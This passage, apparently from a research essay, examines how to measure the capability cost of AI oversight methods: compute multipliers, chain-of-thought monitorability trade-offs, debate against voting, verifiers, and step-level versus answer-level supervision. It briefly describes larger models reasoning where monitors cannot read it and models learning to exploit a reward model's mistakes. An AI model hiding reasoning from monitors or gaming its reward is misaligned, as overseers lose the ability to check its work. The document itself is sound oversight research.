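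All of these figures are optimistic, because real attempts are not independent and a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems. Suppose the prover always solves half of the problems and solves each of the others one time in five. Its average is still 60%, but four attempts give 79.5% and it needs a fifth to pass 80%, so the tax rises from 100% to 400%. Now suppose a quarter of the problems are beyond it and it solves the rest 80% of the time. The average is again 60%, but no number of attempts can take it past 75%, so extra inference compute cannot fully recover the lost accuracy. To find out which case applies, researchers can sample many answers per problem and record how many problems the model never solves.

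Real checkers also make mistakes. Suppose again that attempts are independent, but the checker accepts every right answer and a quarter of wrong ones, and the system picks at random among the accepted answers. Two attempts then give 78% accuracy, so the prover needs three to reach 80%. If the checker accepts more than 37.5% of wrong answers, the prover can't reach 80% with any number of attempts, because too many of the accepted answers are wrong. If a method makes solutions easier to check, the checker should make fewer mistakes, and the constrained run should need fewer attempts than an equally accurate model whose solutions are harder to check. This may offset part of the method's capability cost.

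The total should also include the checker's compute. Davidson and colleagues reviewed a technique in which a verifier rates 100 candidate solutions and submits the best, and they estimate that it uses 200 times the compute of one answer. That would fit a verifier that uses about as much compute per solution as the model that wrote it. At that rate, best-of-2 takes two answers and two checks, or four times the compute of one answer, so the tax is 300%. With a verifier as small as the one in the original prover–verifier experiment, the checks would add very little.

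Finally, the unit is accurate only if both models use the same compute per answer. In the original experiment, the correctness-only model wrote longer solutions than the helpful prover. If its solutions were twice as long (an invented figure), two answers from the helpful prover would use no more compute than one from the baseline, and the 100% tax would be zero. Researchers should therefore count the tokens each system generates, giving more weight to tokens from a larger model.

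### Less compute in training

One can also express the cost in training compute, by working out how much less compute an ordinary model would need to match the constrained one. This reverses a measure that Davidson and colleagues developed for improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. They define it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute and with the improvement added, such as a new tool or prompting method.
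3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means the improvement raises performance on that test as much as using five times the training compute would. A gain below 1 is a capability cost. Davidson and colleagues credit earlier work by Hilton and colleagues with a similar approach.

The review includes an oversight method, step-by-step feedback, that had a compute-equivalent gain of about 8 on a mathematics benchmark compared with training a verifier only on final answers. The extra training took about 0.001% of the original training compute. Measured by compute-equivalent gain, step-by-step feedback has a strongly negative capability cost, but the review leaves out the human labour the method requires.

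The gain also varies greatly between tests of the same model. For the training that produced InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions, more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, and no gain on many others. They relied on published results rather than their own experiments, and have little confidence in any single estimate.

Shilov and colleagues used the reversed measure, which they call a compute penalty. Their method reserves a small part of the network for an unwanted subject, lets text about that subject update only the reserved part, and sets that part to zero after training. They applied it to biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. To convert losses into compute, they trained four ordinary models with 34 to 254 million parameters and fitted a curve to each test set:

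$$\ell = a\,C^{-\beta}$$

where ℓ is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and β are constants. Given any model's loss, one can solve for the compute at which an ordinary model would have the same loss. The penalty is the percentage by which that falls short of the compute actually used.

| Test set | New method | Filtering out biology | Filtering out biology and related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
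| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The biology row measures the benefit, because the researchers wanted the model to be bad at biology, and the other rows measure the cost. The 5% means that an ordinary model could have matched the new method's general knowledge with 5% less training compute (the paper also gives 6% for this figure). The filtered models did better than the baseline on general knowledge because they trained for the same number of steps, with general articles replacing the removed ones, so much of that "negative cost" comes from a difference in training data.

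Rathi and Radford call the same quantity a compute slowdown and express it as a multiple. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, they report a slowdown of more than 7,000 times for token filtering and about 30 times for document filtering. Both figures are for medicine, the subject they wanted to remove, so they measure the intended effect of filtering rather than its capability cost. They saw no noticeable loss on multiple-choice questions about other subjects.

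The largest figures are the least certain. Rathi and Radford's models span about two orders of magnitude in compute, so a factor of 7,000 seems to depend on extrapolating well below their smallest model. Shilov and colleagues' 99% penalty has the same problem to a lesser degree, but their 5% figure falls between models they trained.

Matching an ordinary model to the constrained one is convenient because it requires only a series of ordinary models. Leike's unit instead measures how much extra compute the constrained system needs to catch up. The two measures can differ. If the constrained method improves more slowly with compute, it might match an ordinary model that used 5% less compute and still need far more than 5% extra to close the gap. Measuring that extra compute for training would require a series of constrained models of different sizes, which costs more to produce.

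### From compute to months

A training cost can also be expressed as a delay. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020, which means doubling every 5.2 months. If a method makes training s times less efficient, the developer can wait until its training runs are s times larger, which takes

$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln s}{\ln 5}$$

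For AI models in general since 2010, Epoch AI gives a growth rate of 4.4 times a year, which makes the delays slightly longer.

| Compute cost | s | Delay at 5× a year | Delay at 4.4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% penalty (general knowledge, Shilov and colleagues) | 1.05 | 0.4 months | 0.4 months |
| 38% penalty (related subjects, Shilov and colleagues) | 1.61 | 3.6 months | 3.9 months |
| Twice the compute | 2 | 5.2 months | 5.6 months |
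| Ten times the compute | 10 | 17.2 months | 18.6 months |

These delays assume that training compute keeps growing at its past rate, which it may not. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, doubling the compute would take about 9 months.

They also assume that only compute improves while the developer waits. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months since 2012. Combined with five-fold annual growth in compute, this means effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, and a two-fold cost becomes a delay of about 3 months. This holds only if the new algorithms work as well with the oversight method as without it.

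The conversion also assumes that the cost stays the same as models grow. A 5% penalty on a 254-million-parameter model might be 1% or 50% at the frontier, so the 12-day delay in the table's first row is an illustration rather than a forecast. A rich developer might also pay for the extra compute instead of waiting. Inference taxes don't convert into months this way, because they add compute to every question for as long as the model is in use.

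### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) combines a trade-off curve with a measure of extra compute. Monitorability here is how well a monitor, usually another model, can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. The researchers measured it with 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. They trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, then gave each one reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. They ran every model at many levels of reasoning effort (how long it reasons before answering) and interpolated between those levels. They measured capability as the average pass rate on three tests of science, mathematics and programming.

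OpenAI then compared monitorability between models with the same capability. A large model thinking briefly and a smaller model thinking for longer can have the same pass rate, and the smaller model is generally easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its thinking where a monitor can't read it, while the smaller model has to write more of its reasoning down. But the smaller model uses more inference compute in total, and OpenAI calls that extra compute the monitorability tax.

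OpenAI also uses the phrase for a loss of capability, measured against a different baseline. Suppose a large model at low effort scores 70% using one unit of compute per question, and a smaller model at high effort needs two units to reach the same score. At equal capability, the tax is 100% extra compute. But the developer could have used the second unit to let the large model think for longer, which might have raised its score to 74%. The tax at equal compute would then be 4 percentage points.

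OpenAI's summary marks the compute multipliers on a chart and describes the trade-off as "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability". It does not single out one pair of models and effort levels as its main result, and its text gives no figure for the extra compute or the gain in monitorability. The direction of the finding is clear, but the summary alone does not support a statement such as "50% more compute gives 10 more points of monitorability".

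The researchers trained each model only once, so chance could explain why their medium-sized model was noticeably off the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off might look worse on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers did not count waiting time, though a smaller model that thinks for longer may take longer to respond. The tax also excludes the expense of training a smaller model, which matters to a developer that has only the large one.

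Part of the benefit may be available with less extra compute. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about its answer, such as whether it had used a hint, made it easier to monitor, especially at low reasoning effort. Monitors gained most when they could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up as well as its reply. Developers can limit these questions to answers that need a closer look. If that were 5% of answers, and each follow-up took as much compute as the original answer, the extra compute would be 5%. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary and tried only a few kinds of question.

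## Giving both systems the same compute

Researchers can convert a gap in ability into a compute figure only if they know how much compute each system used, and the two systems often used very different amounts. If a method that makes nine calls to a model beats a single call to the same model, the extra calls may explain the whole gain and hide any capability cost of the method. The baseline can also use more compute than the method, as the correctness-only model did when it wrote longer solutions than the helpful prover.

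When two systems use different amounts of compute, researchers can match them by giving both the same amount. They can also count the extra compute against the method, which means letting the method keep it and giving the baseline an equal amount to use in whatever way helps it most. The choice depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether writing clearly makes a model worse at mathematics should match as much as possible. A developer deciding whether to adopt a method needs to know what else the same money could have bought, so the comparison should count everything the method uses.

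### Where compute can differ

| Source of compute | Does the requirement itself reduce ability? | What does a developer give up by adopting the method? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Match | Match, or charge the difference if the method needs another model |
| Reinforcement-learning steps and samples | Match the practice each model gets at the task | Match the total |
| Training the verifier or critic | Leave out | Charge, spread over expected use |
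| Tokens per answer | Match the limit and report actual use | Charge |
| Number of samples | Match | Charge |
| The checker's own inference | Leave out if it only measures the result | Charge, unless the baseline needs checking too |

Pretraining compute is usually the easiest to match, because both runs can start from the same saved model. The exception is when the oversight method is to use a different model, such as replacing a large model with a smaller one whose reasoning is easier to monitor.

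In reinforcement learning, researchers often match the number of steps, but a step is one update to the model's weights and can use few attempts or many, short or long. The number of tokens generated in training is a better measure. Even then, the two systems may practise different things. If both runs in the prover–verifier game used 100,000 attempts (an invented figure), the baseline would practise being right 100,000 times and the prover only about 50,000 times, because of its sneaky role. A baseline that stops at 50,000 attempts is better for testing whether the pressure to be convincing lowers accuracy. For a developer deciding whether to use the method, the 100,000-attempt baseline is better, because the method's compute includes the sneaky attempts. It also includes the earlier rounds, whose provers only supplied solutions for training the verifier.

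A verifier or critic is trained once, and the baseline has no equivalent step, so the compute this training adds per answer depends on how much the developer will use the system. If the training takes as much compute as answering a million questions, it adds 1% to the compute for a system that will answer 100 million questions and doubles it for one that will answer a million.

The same amount of compute can go toward longer answers or more samples, and the baseline should be allowed any split between the two. Limiting the length of each answer could cut off the baseline's reasoning, and limiting the number of answers could prevent it from benefiting from voting.

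The checker's inference should count toward the method's compute when only the method uses a checker. If a person or a monitor will review every answer anyway, checking is common to both systems and cancels out. If the method's solutions are quicker to check, the savings may even count in its favor.

### Debate against voting

Multi-agent debate is a well-documented case of a result that changes when both systems get the same compute. In this method, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the most common final answer is chosen. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) reported higher accuracy than ordinary inference on six benchmarks.

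The studies that followed test debate and verification as ways to raise accuracy. They do not test whether debate helps a weaker judge supervise a stronger model, which is its purpose as an oversight method. They are still relevant to debate's capability cost, because a real gain in accuracy would offset some of the extra compute.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the debate experiment with the same prompts and a GPT-3.5 model. They used all 1,319 grade-school math problems in the GSM8K test set, while the earlier study used 100. Three copies of the model answered each problem and then debated for two rounds, producing nine responses per problem. They compared debate with majority voting, in which the model answers the same question several times independently and the most common answer is chosen.

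| Responses per problem | Debate | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 76.7% (a single answer) |
| 3 | | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% (after one round) | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% (after two rounds) | 88.2% |

Debate with nine responses scores 6.3 points higher than a single answer but 5.2 points lower than a vote among nine responses. The original study compared it with a vote among three, which debate beats by half a point. The models are now old, but the result shaped later work.

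*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), originally titled *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, extended the test to five debate methods, nine benchmarks and four models, with about six model calls per question. No debate method significantly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With more tokens, voting improved, while the debate methods either did not improve steadily or still did worse than voting at a similar number of tokens.

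Their results for GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, show how much the choice of baseline matters. The original form of debate scored 74.7%, compared with 65.3% for a direct answer, 80.7% for a single step-by-step answer and 82.1% for voting. Some of debate's 7.4-point deficit against voting comes from prompting rather than compute, because the debate instructions did not explicitly ask for step-by-step reasoning, and adding that request improved debate in a separate test.

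Zhang and colleagues also found that debate improved when the agents mixed two different models. Over the nine benchmarks, the original form of debate averaged 76.7% with mixed models, while single step-by-step answers from the same two models averaged 72.5%. Debate again had more compute, so this comparison doesn't show whether voting among mixed models would have done as well. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested this with small open models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They had 80 teams of three different models debate for three rounds, and compared each team with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. Debate scored about one point lower than voting, 88.4% to 89.4%.

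The same study compared debate among copies of one model with voting, for 23 models, and found that they tied:

| Average over four tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 80.4% |
| Debate, three agents and three rounds | 84.4% |
| Majority vote over nine answers | 84.8% |

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* offers a possible explanation, which it credits to earlier work by Choi and colleagues. Suppose each agent assigns probabilities to the possible answers and updates them after hearing from its neighbours. If an agent's initial probabilities equal its neighbours' average, the probability it gives to the right answer does not change on average after the exchange. Debate can therefore change how much the agents agree without making them right more often. As the paper notes, this result depends on that symmetry, so it may not apply when one agent knows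 something the others don't, as is often the case in debates meant for oversight.

However, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) found that debate can outscore voting under the same compute limit. It tried many settings of each technique with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The limit was about 20 times the compute of a single answer, measured as estimated running time. The best scores were 68.7% for voting, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for "mixture of agents", compared with 64.3% for a single answer. In mixture of agents, several copies of the model propose answers, further layers of copies combine them, and a final copy writes the result.

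Each of these figures is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so debate's 1.3-point lead over voting could be chance. The researchers argue that the overall pattern is still clear because similar settings gave similar results. But debate has two settings to vary (agents and rounds) and voting has one, and picking the best of more attempts on the same questions tends to inflate a method's score. Even so, voting was the best choice when the budget was at most three times the compute of a single answer.

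### Verification and its compute

A verifier can pick out a right answer that only one attempt in ten produces, which majority voting would discard. It also uses compute of its own. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, studied verifiers that write out their reasoning about a solution before giving a verdict. Such a verifier can check the same solution several times and average the verdicts. If a system writes S solutions and checks each one V times, its compute is

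$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

where λ is the length of a verification divided by the length of a solution, and the unit is the compute of one solution. Voting has V = 0, so its compute is just S.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B solved 128 competition mathematics problems, and a fine-tuned copy checked the solutions. Each check used twice as much compute as a solution (λ = 2). With 32 checks per solution, verification needed only a quarter as many solutions as voting to do equally well, but it used about 16 times as much compute, because each solution and its checks used 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units.

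The researchers then plotted every combination of solutions and verifications against its total compute. Verification still needed 8 times the compute to match voting, and was ahead only at larger budgets. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Verification's best result was 3.8% better than voting's, or about five of the 128 problems, and used 128 times the compute.

The pattern held for larger models and for a model trained to reason at length, although the gain varied. On a harder set of competition problems, verification nearly doubled voting's success rate with 256 times the compute. A developer with little compute per question should use voting, while one with a few very difficult questions and a lot of compute may do better with a verifier.

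The quality of the verifier changes the result too. The fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than one working from a prompt alone. The formula for C counts only inference, so it leaves out the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating the training examples with GPT-4o, a stronger model. This omission matters little to a company that will use the verifier for years, but it could change the ranking for someone who needs the verifier for one small job.

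### Two solvers, a critic and a judge

An invented example shows how to count the compute. An oversight method makes four calls to the same model. Two solvers answer a 200-token question, a critic reads and assesses both answers, and a judge reads everything and chooses an answer.

| Call | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| First solver | 200 | 1,000 |
| Second solver | 200 | 1,000 |
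| Critic | 2,200 | 600 |
| Judge | 2,800 | 400 |
| Total | 5,400 | 3,000 |

The baseline is a single solver that reads 200 tokens and writes 1,000 for each answer, then takes a majority vote over its answers. How many answers should it get?

- Counting tokens written, it gets three.
- Counting calls, it gets four.
- Counting all tokens, it gets seven, because 8,400 / 1,200 = 7.

Researchers have matched compute in different units. Huang and colleagues matched the number of responses, and Zhang and colleagues matched the number of calls. Singhi and colleagues counted tokens written, while *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024), an early comparison of seven reasoning strategies, counted both queries and tokens. The choice matters for debate because agents reread each other's answers in every round. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, debate and voting wrote nearly the same number of tokens,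 but debate used 3.4 times as many in total.

To compare accuracy, suppose every question has two possible answers. On 70% of the questions, a solver is right 80% of the time. The other 30% are misleading, and the solver is right on them only 30% of the time. A single answer from the solver is therefore right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65% of the time.

The judge accepts the solvers' answer when they agree, and picks the right answer 60% of the time when they disagree. On ordinary questions, both solvers are right 64% of the time and they disagree 32% of the time, so the method is right 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.6 = 83.2% of the time. On misleading questions, the same calculation gives 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.6 = 34.2%. Overall, the method is right 68.5% of the time.

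With a larger budget, the method can run three or nine times and take the most common result, while the single solver writes more answers:

| Tokens written per question | Method | Single solver with voting | Method's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 68.5% (1 run) | 69.2% (3 answers) | −0.7 |
| 9,000 | 72.9% (3 runs) | 71.6% (9 answers) | +1.3 |
| 27,000 | 74.1% (9 runs) | 70.4% (27 answers) | +3.7 |

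At the smallest budget, the method is 3.5 points better than one answer, 0.7 points worse than three answers and 2.9 points worse than the seven answers that would use the same total tokens. It does worse than voting because, after the first two answers, it spends 1,000 tokens on a critic and a judge, while voting spends them on a third answer. When the first two answers disagree, the judge is right 60% of the time and the third answer 62%.

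Voting does worse with 27 answers than with nine, because on misleading questions more votes make the popular wrong answer more likely to win. A sensible developer would stop at nine answers and leave the remaining tokens unused. The fair baseline at 27,000 tokens is therefore the best result achievable with that many tokens or fewer, which is 71.6%. Against this baseline, the method's lead is 2.5 points instead of 3.7.

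Skipping unnecessary calls also reduces token use. The solvers agree on 65% of questions, so a system that used the critic and judge only for disagreements would write 2,350 tokens on average. Comparing it with a baseline that always writes three answers would be unfair, because a voting baseline can also stop when its first two answers agree, and then it averages 2,350 tokens as well.

The difference in compute can be much larger in practice. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a single copy of a small reasoning model scored 85% with 1,473 tokens per question. Debate raised the score to 90% but used 21,472 tokens, 14.6 times as many. A baseline with roughly the same compute would be a vote over about 14 answers from the single model.

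### Why a curve is better than a single budget

Researchers who tested only the smallest budget in the example would have reported a capability cost, while those who tested only the largest would have reported a gain. Plotting each system's accuracy against compute shows where the curves cross and lets developers read off the result at their own budget.

Real curves can cross as well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single model with debate and other multi-agent designs on questions that require several facts. They set six limits on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before its answer. The averages over four models and two sets of questions were:

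| Thinking tokens allowed | Single model | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Debate leads by 8 points at 100 tokens, trails by 3 at 1,000 and nearly catches up at 10,000. Tran and Kiela note that the models do no useful reasoning at 100 tokens. The token budget also excludes prompts and final answers, so the debaters may have done some of their reasoning in text that didn't count toward it.

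They also give a theoretical reason to expect the single model to do well. Agents derive their messages from the full context, so the messages can't reveal more about the right answer than the context does. A model that sees the whole context and uses it perfectly can therefore do at least as well as one that sees only the messages. Real models use long or noisy contexts imperfectly, though. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a sequential multi-agent system did better than the single model.

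### What equal budgets leave unequal

Giving two systems the same compute limit doesn't guarantee that they use the same amount. In Tran and Kiela's tests, the visible reasoning of Google's Gemini models levelled off well below the limit when a single model answered. Under the same 1,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much reasoning in a multi-agent system as it did alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of iterations, but according to *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), the single agents took 7.2 turns on average and the centrally coordinated teams took 27.7. The 2026 study instead enforces a limit on everything that any agent writes during a task, including hidden reasoning and messages between agents.

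Limits on text length can also harm one system more than the other. Ferreira and colleagues first found that debate was 1.84 points worse than voting. But some debate transcripts had grown too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The agents had no room left to answer, and the scoring counted their empty replies as wrong. With a larger window, the deficit shrank to 0.06 points. On the hardest questions, debate seemed to have an edge until the researchers found that a cap on output length had handicapped voting.

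Commercial providers also usually charge less for tokens read than for tokens written. If reading costs a fifth as much, the four-call method in the example costs about as much as 3.9 single answers. The underlying computation differs between reading and writing too. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate time from the arithmetic a chip must do and how often it must load the model's weights from memory. The model can read a whole prompt in one pass, but it must load the weights again for every token it writes. Requests served together share each load.

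In their set-up, with 16 requests at a time, writing a token takes about 12 times as long as reading one, according to the formulas. The four-call method then takes as much time as 3.4 single answers. With about 200 requests at a time, writing and reading a token would take equally long, and the method would take as much time as seven single answers. The fair baseline for the same system can therefore change with how busy the servers are.

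Methods that use the same number of tokens can also differ in how long the user waits. Three independent answers can run in parallel, so the user waits for about 1,000 tokens. In the four-call method, the critic must wait for the solvers and the judge must wait for the critic, so the user waits for about 2,000. A single solver that used all 3,000 tokens in one chain of reasoning would be the slowest. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate took 1.6 times as long as voting. The difference matters for a chatbot but hardly at all for a job that runs overnight.

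In training, the equivalent problem is comparing runs before both have finished improving. Suppose that after 4,000 steps the baseline has levelled off at 80%, while the constrained run is at 70% and gaining a point every 1,000 steps. The gap at matched steps is 10 points. If the constrained run levels off at 73%, most of that gap is permanent, but if it keeps climbing to 80%, the method only makes training slower. Researchers can tell these cases apart by training for longer and plotting both curves. They should then report the gap at matched compute, which a developer with a fixed budget would see, and the gap once both runs have levelled off, along with the number of extra steps the method needed.

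A run can also continue for too long. Both models in the original prover–verifier experiment lost accuracy late in training, so a comparison at matched steps can measure either one after its accuracy has peaked. Researchers can avoid this by choosing each run's best checkpoint on a separate set of problems, provided they save checkpoints equally often and count compute up to the same limit for both.

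## Giving both systems the same data and labels

Two runs that use the same compute can still train on different data and labels. Oversight methods often come with extra supervision, such as human judgements of each step in a solution. If the baseline gets nothing comparable, this supervision can raise the constrained run's score and hide a capability cost. A method can also use up data that would otherwise have trained the model, which lowers the model's score and can create a capability cost.

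The prover–verifier game gives half of the problems to the verifier. In Kim and Lee's rerun, that left the same 8,000 for the prover and the correctness-only solver, which is a fair comparison for testing whether having to write clearly lowers accuracy. But a developer who skipped the game would have no verifier to train and could use all 16,000 problems, so adopting the game may lower accuracy by more than the measured gap.

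### What has to match

A data-matched comparison holds five things equal:

| What to match | How it can differ | Likely effect on the measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | A verifier takes half of them, and the baseline trains on all | Raises it |
| Type of label | People mark every step for the method, and a program checks only final answers for the baseline | Lowers it |
| Number of labels | The baseline gets ten times as many cheap labels | Raises it |
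| Style of the examples | The method's examples have much shorter reasoning than the model normally writes | Raises it |
| Number of updates | The method adds a stage of training that the baseline skips | Raises it if the model forgets old skills, lowers it if the stage teaches the tested skill |

The type of label is the hardest to match, because step-by-step feedback consists of giving a particular type of label. Researchers can still equalise the number of solutions labelled or the money spent on labelling. If a person needs two minutes to mark the steps of one solution, marking 10,000 solutions takes about 330 hours, while a program can check 10,000 final answers in seconds. Training both systems on the same 10,000 solutions shows how much more a model learns from step labels. A developer would also want to know what else the labellers could have done in those 330 hours, such as writing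 new problems with known answers.

### Step labels against answer labels

Process supervision is feedback on reasoning steps, and outcome supervision is feedback on final answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two on a language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K grade-school math problems. In the outcome version, the model wrote many solutions and trained on those that reached the right answer. In the process version, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. Each system then wrote 96 solutions per test problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model, a model trained to score solutions.

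| Training | How the system chose its answer | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

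The process version made slightly fewer errors on final answers, so it seems to have lost no capability, but it also had much more supervision. The outcome version needed one to four label tokens per question, while a written solution has hundreds. The human solutions may have taught some mathematics as well as a clearer way of writing it, and this could have made up for a small loss of capability.

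The two reward models in the bottom rows are no better matched. The answer-trained model learned from 96 automatically graded solutions to each of about 7,100 problems, or some 680,000 solutions in all. The step-trained model started from the answer-trained model's weights and then learned from 1,560 solutions that people had marked. Its 0.7-point advantage, about nine test problems, is therefore the gain from adding a few step labels to a very large number of answer labels, and is only weak evidence of what step labels can do alone.

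The difference in reasoning errors is clearer. Models that learned only from final answers reached more right answers by wrong steps. These figures are rough because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the top row would be 7.9% if both raters had to see a mistake, and 31.7% if one were enough.

### The repair in *Let's Verify Step by Step*

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model and harder competition problems. One fixed model from the GPT-4 family wrote all the solutions, up to 1,860 for each test problem, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. The reward model trained on steps picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it reached 72.9%,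 against 63.8% for the reward model trained on answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

The researchers say that these two reward models are not directly comparable. The step-trained one learned from about 75,000 solutions that people had marked. Most of these looked convincing but reached the wrong answer, and only 14% ended correctly. The answer-trained one learned from a separate set of randomly chosen solutions, roughly ten times larger. In a smaller experiment, choosing convincing wrong solutions was about as useful as having 2.6 times as much randomly chosen data. If that held at the larger scale, it would not make up for the tenfold difference, so the answer-trained model probably had the advantage in quantity. The step-trained model had better labels, because the answer-trained model's labels came from a program that checked only the final answer and so marked solutions as correct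 even when they reached it by faulty reasoning.

To repair this, Lightman and colleagues trained much smaller reward models, whose pretraining had used about 200 times less compute. Human labels for so many solutions would have been too expensive, so their large step-trained reward model took the place of the human labellers. They drew between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

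- Step labels from the large reward model, up to the first step it judged wrong.
- One label per solution from the large reward model, which counted a solution as right only if it judged every step right.
- One label per solution from an automatic check of the final answer.

The comparison between the top two is the cleanest, because one judge supplies both kinds of label and the only difference is how much of its judgement the small model receives. Suppose a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step seven. A single label records that the solution is wrong, which is at most one bit. Step labels also record where it went wrong, which adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits if the first mistake is equally likely to be at any step. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake to keep the advantage of step labels from growing.

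Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, across three repeated runs. Single labels from the large reward model also gave better results than the automatic check, so answer labels are weaker partly because some solutions are graded wrongly. The researchers think the large model's single labels are the fairer baseline, but leave the choice to the reader. Their view is reasonable, because lucky correct answers are unusually common in mathematics problems with one short answer.

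Some differences may remain. The appendices describe one pass through the data for answer-trained models and two for step-trained ones, although the researchers found that the second pass mattered less on larger datasets. The judge had also learned from step labels, so it may have been better at locating errors than at judging whole solutions.

Lightman and colleagues found that step labels produced a better reward model for choosing among solutions. They conclude that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", which is broader than their evidence supports. They never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the feedback, so their results don't show whether training on step feedback would have made it more capable.

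The same experiment may explain why the DeepMind study found almost no difference. A few step labels gave results similar to those from many answer labels, and step labels did better once there were many of them. Both findings can be right, because the measured capability cost of step-by-step feedback depends on how many labels each side gets.

### What newer work has changed

Later researchers have found ways to get information about steps from answer labels, which gives a stronger baseline. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier to reason about a solution before judging it, and rewards the verifier only when its verdict on the whole solution is right. A verifier that spots the faulty step is more likely to reach the right verdict, so training improves its judgment of steps without step labels. *BioPRM* (2026), a study of laboratory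 protocols, also cites earlier work that derived step rewards from answer labels under certain assumptions. A comparison with a plain answer-trained model from 2023 may therefore credit step labels with gains that a modern baseline could get without them.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) shows how to give a method and its baselines the same kinds of supervision. The method trains on a fifth of OpenAI's step-labelled data, plus three answer-labelled examples for every step-labelled one. Comparing it only with models trained on one kind of label would give it an unfair advantage, so the paper also includes baselines that learn from both.

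The results are more mixed when step feedback trains the model that writes the solutions. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with step-level rewards reached 78.73% on one data-analysis benchmark and 64.84% on another, ahead of a model rewarded only for outcomes. With outcome rewards, the model's answers became less varied and the reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps. But the step rewards came from a separately trained reward model, so that run also benefited from the reward model's training data.

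Step-by-step feedback could reduce capability in some settings. A learned reward model makes systematic mistakes, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained against one can learn to exploit those mistakes without reasoning any better. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that step feedback can encourage long or unnecessary reasoning, which would use more compute. The advantage of step feedback may also not carry over to harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that step-trained reward models mostly fail on mathematics harder than GSM8K and the competition set OpenAI used, and do worse there than language models prompted to criticise each step. Step-by-step feedback seems to improve the choice among solutions to familiar kinds of problems, but its effect on capability as a training signal is still uncertain.

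### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

Unmatched data can also make a method seem to reduce capability more than it does. Safety fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of refusing harmful requests, is the best-measured example. It isn't an oversight method, because it doesn't make the model's work easier to check, but any method that adds a stage of fine-tuning raises the same problem.

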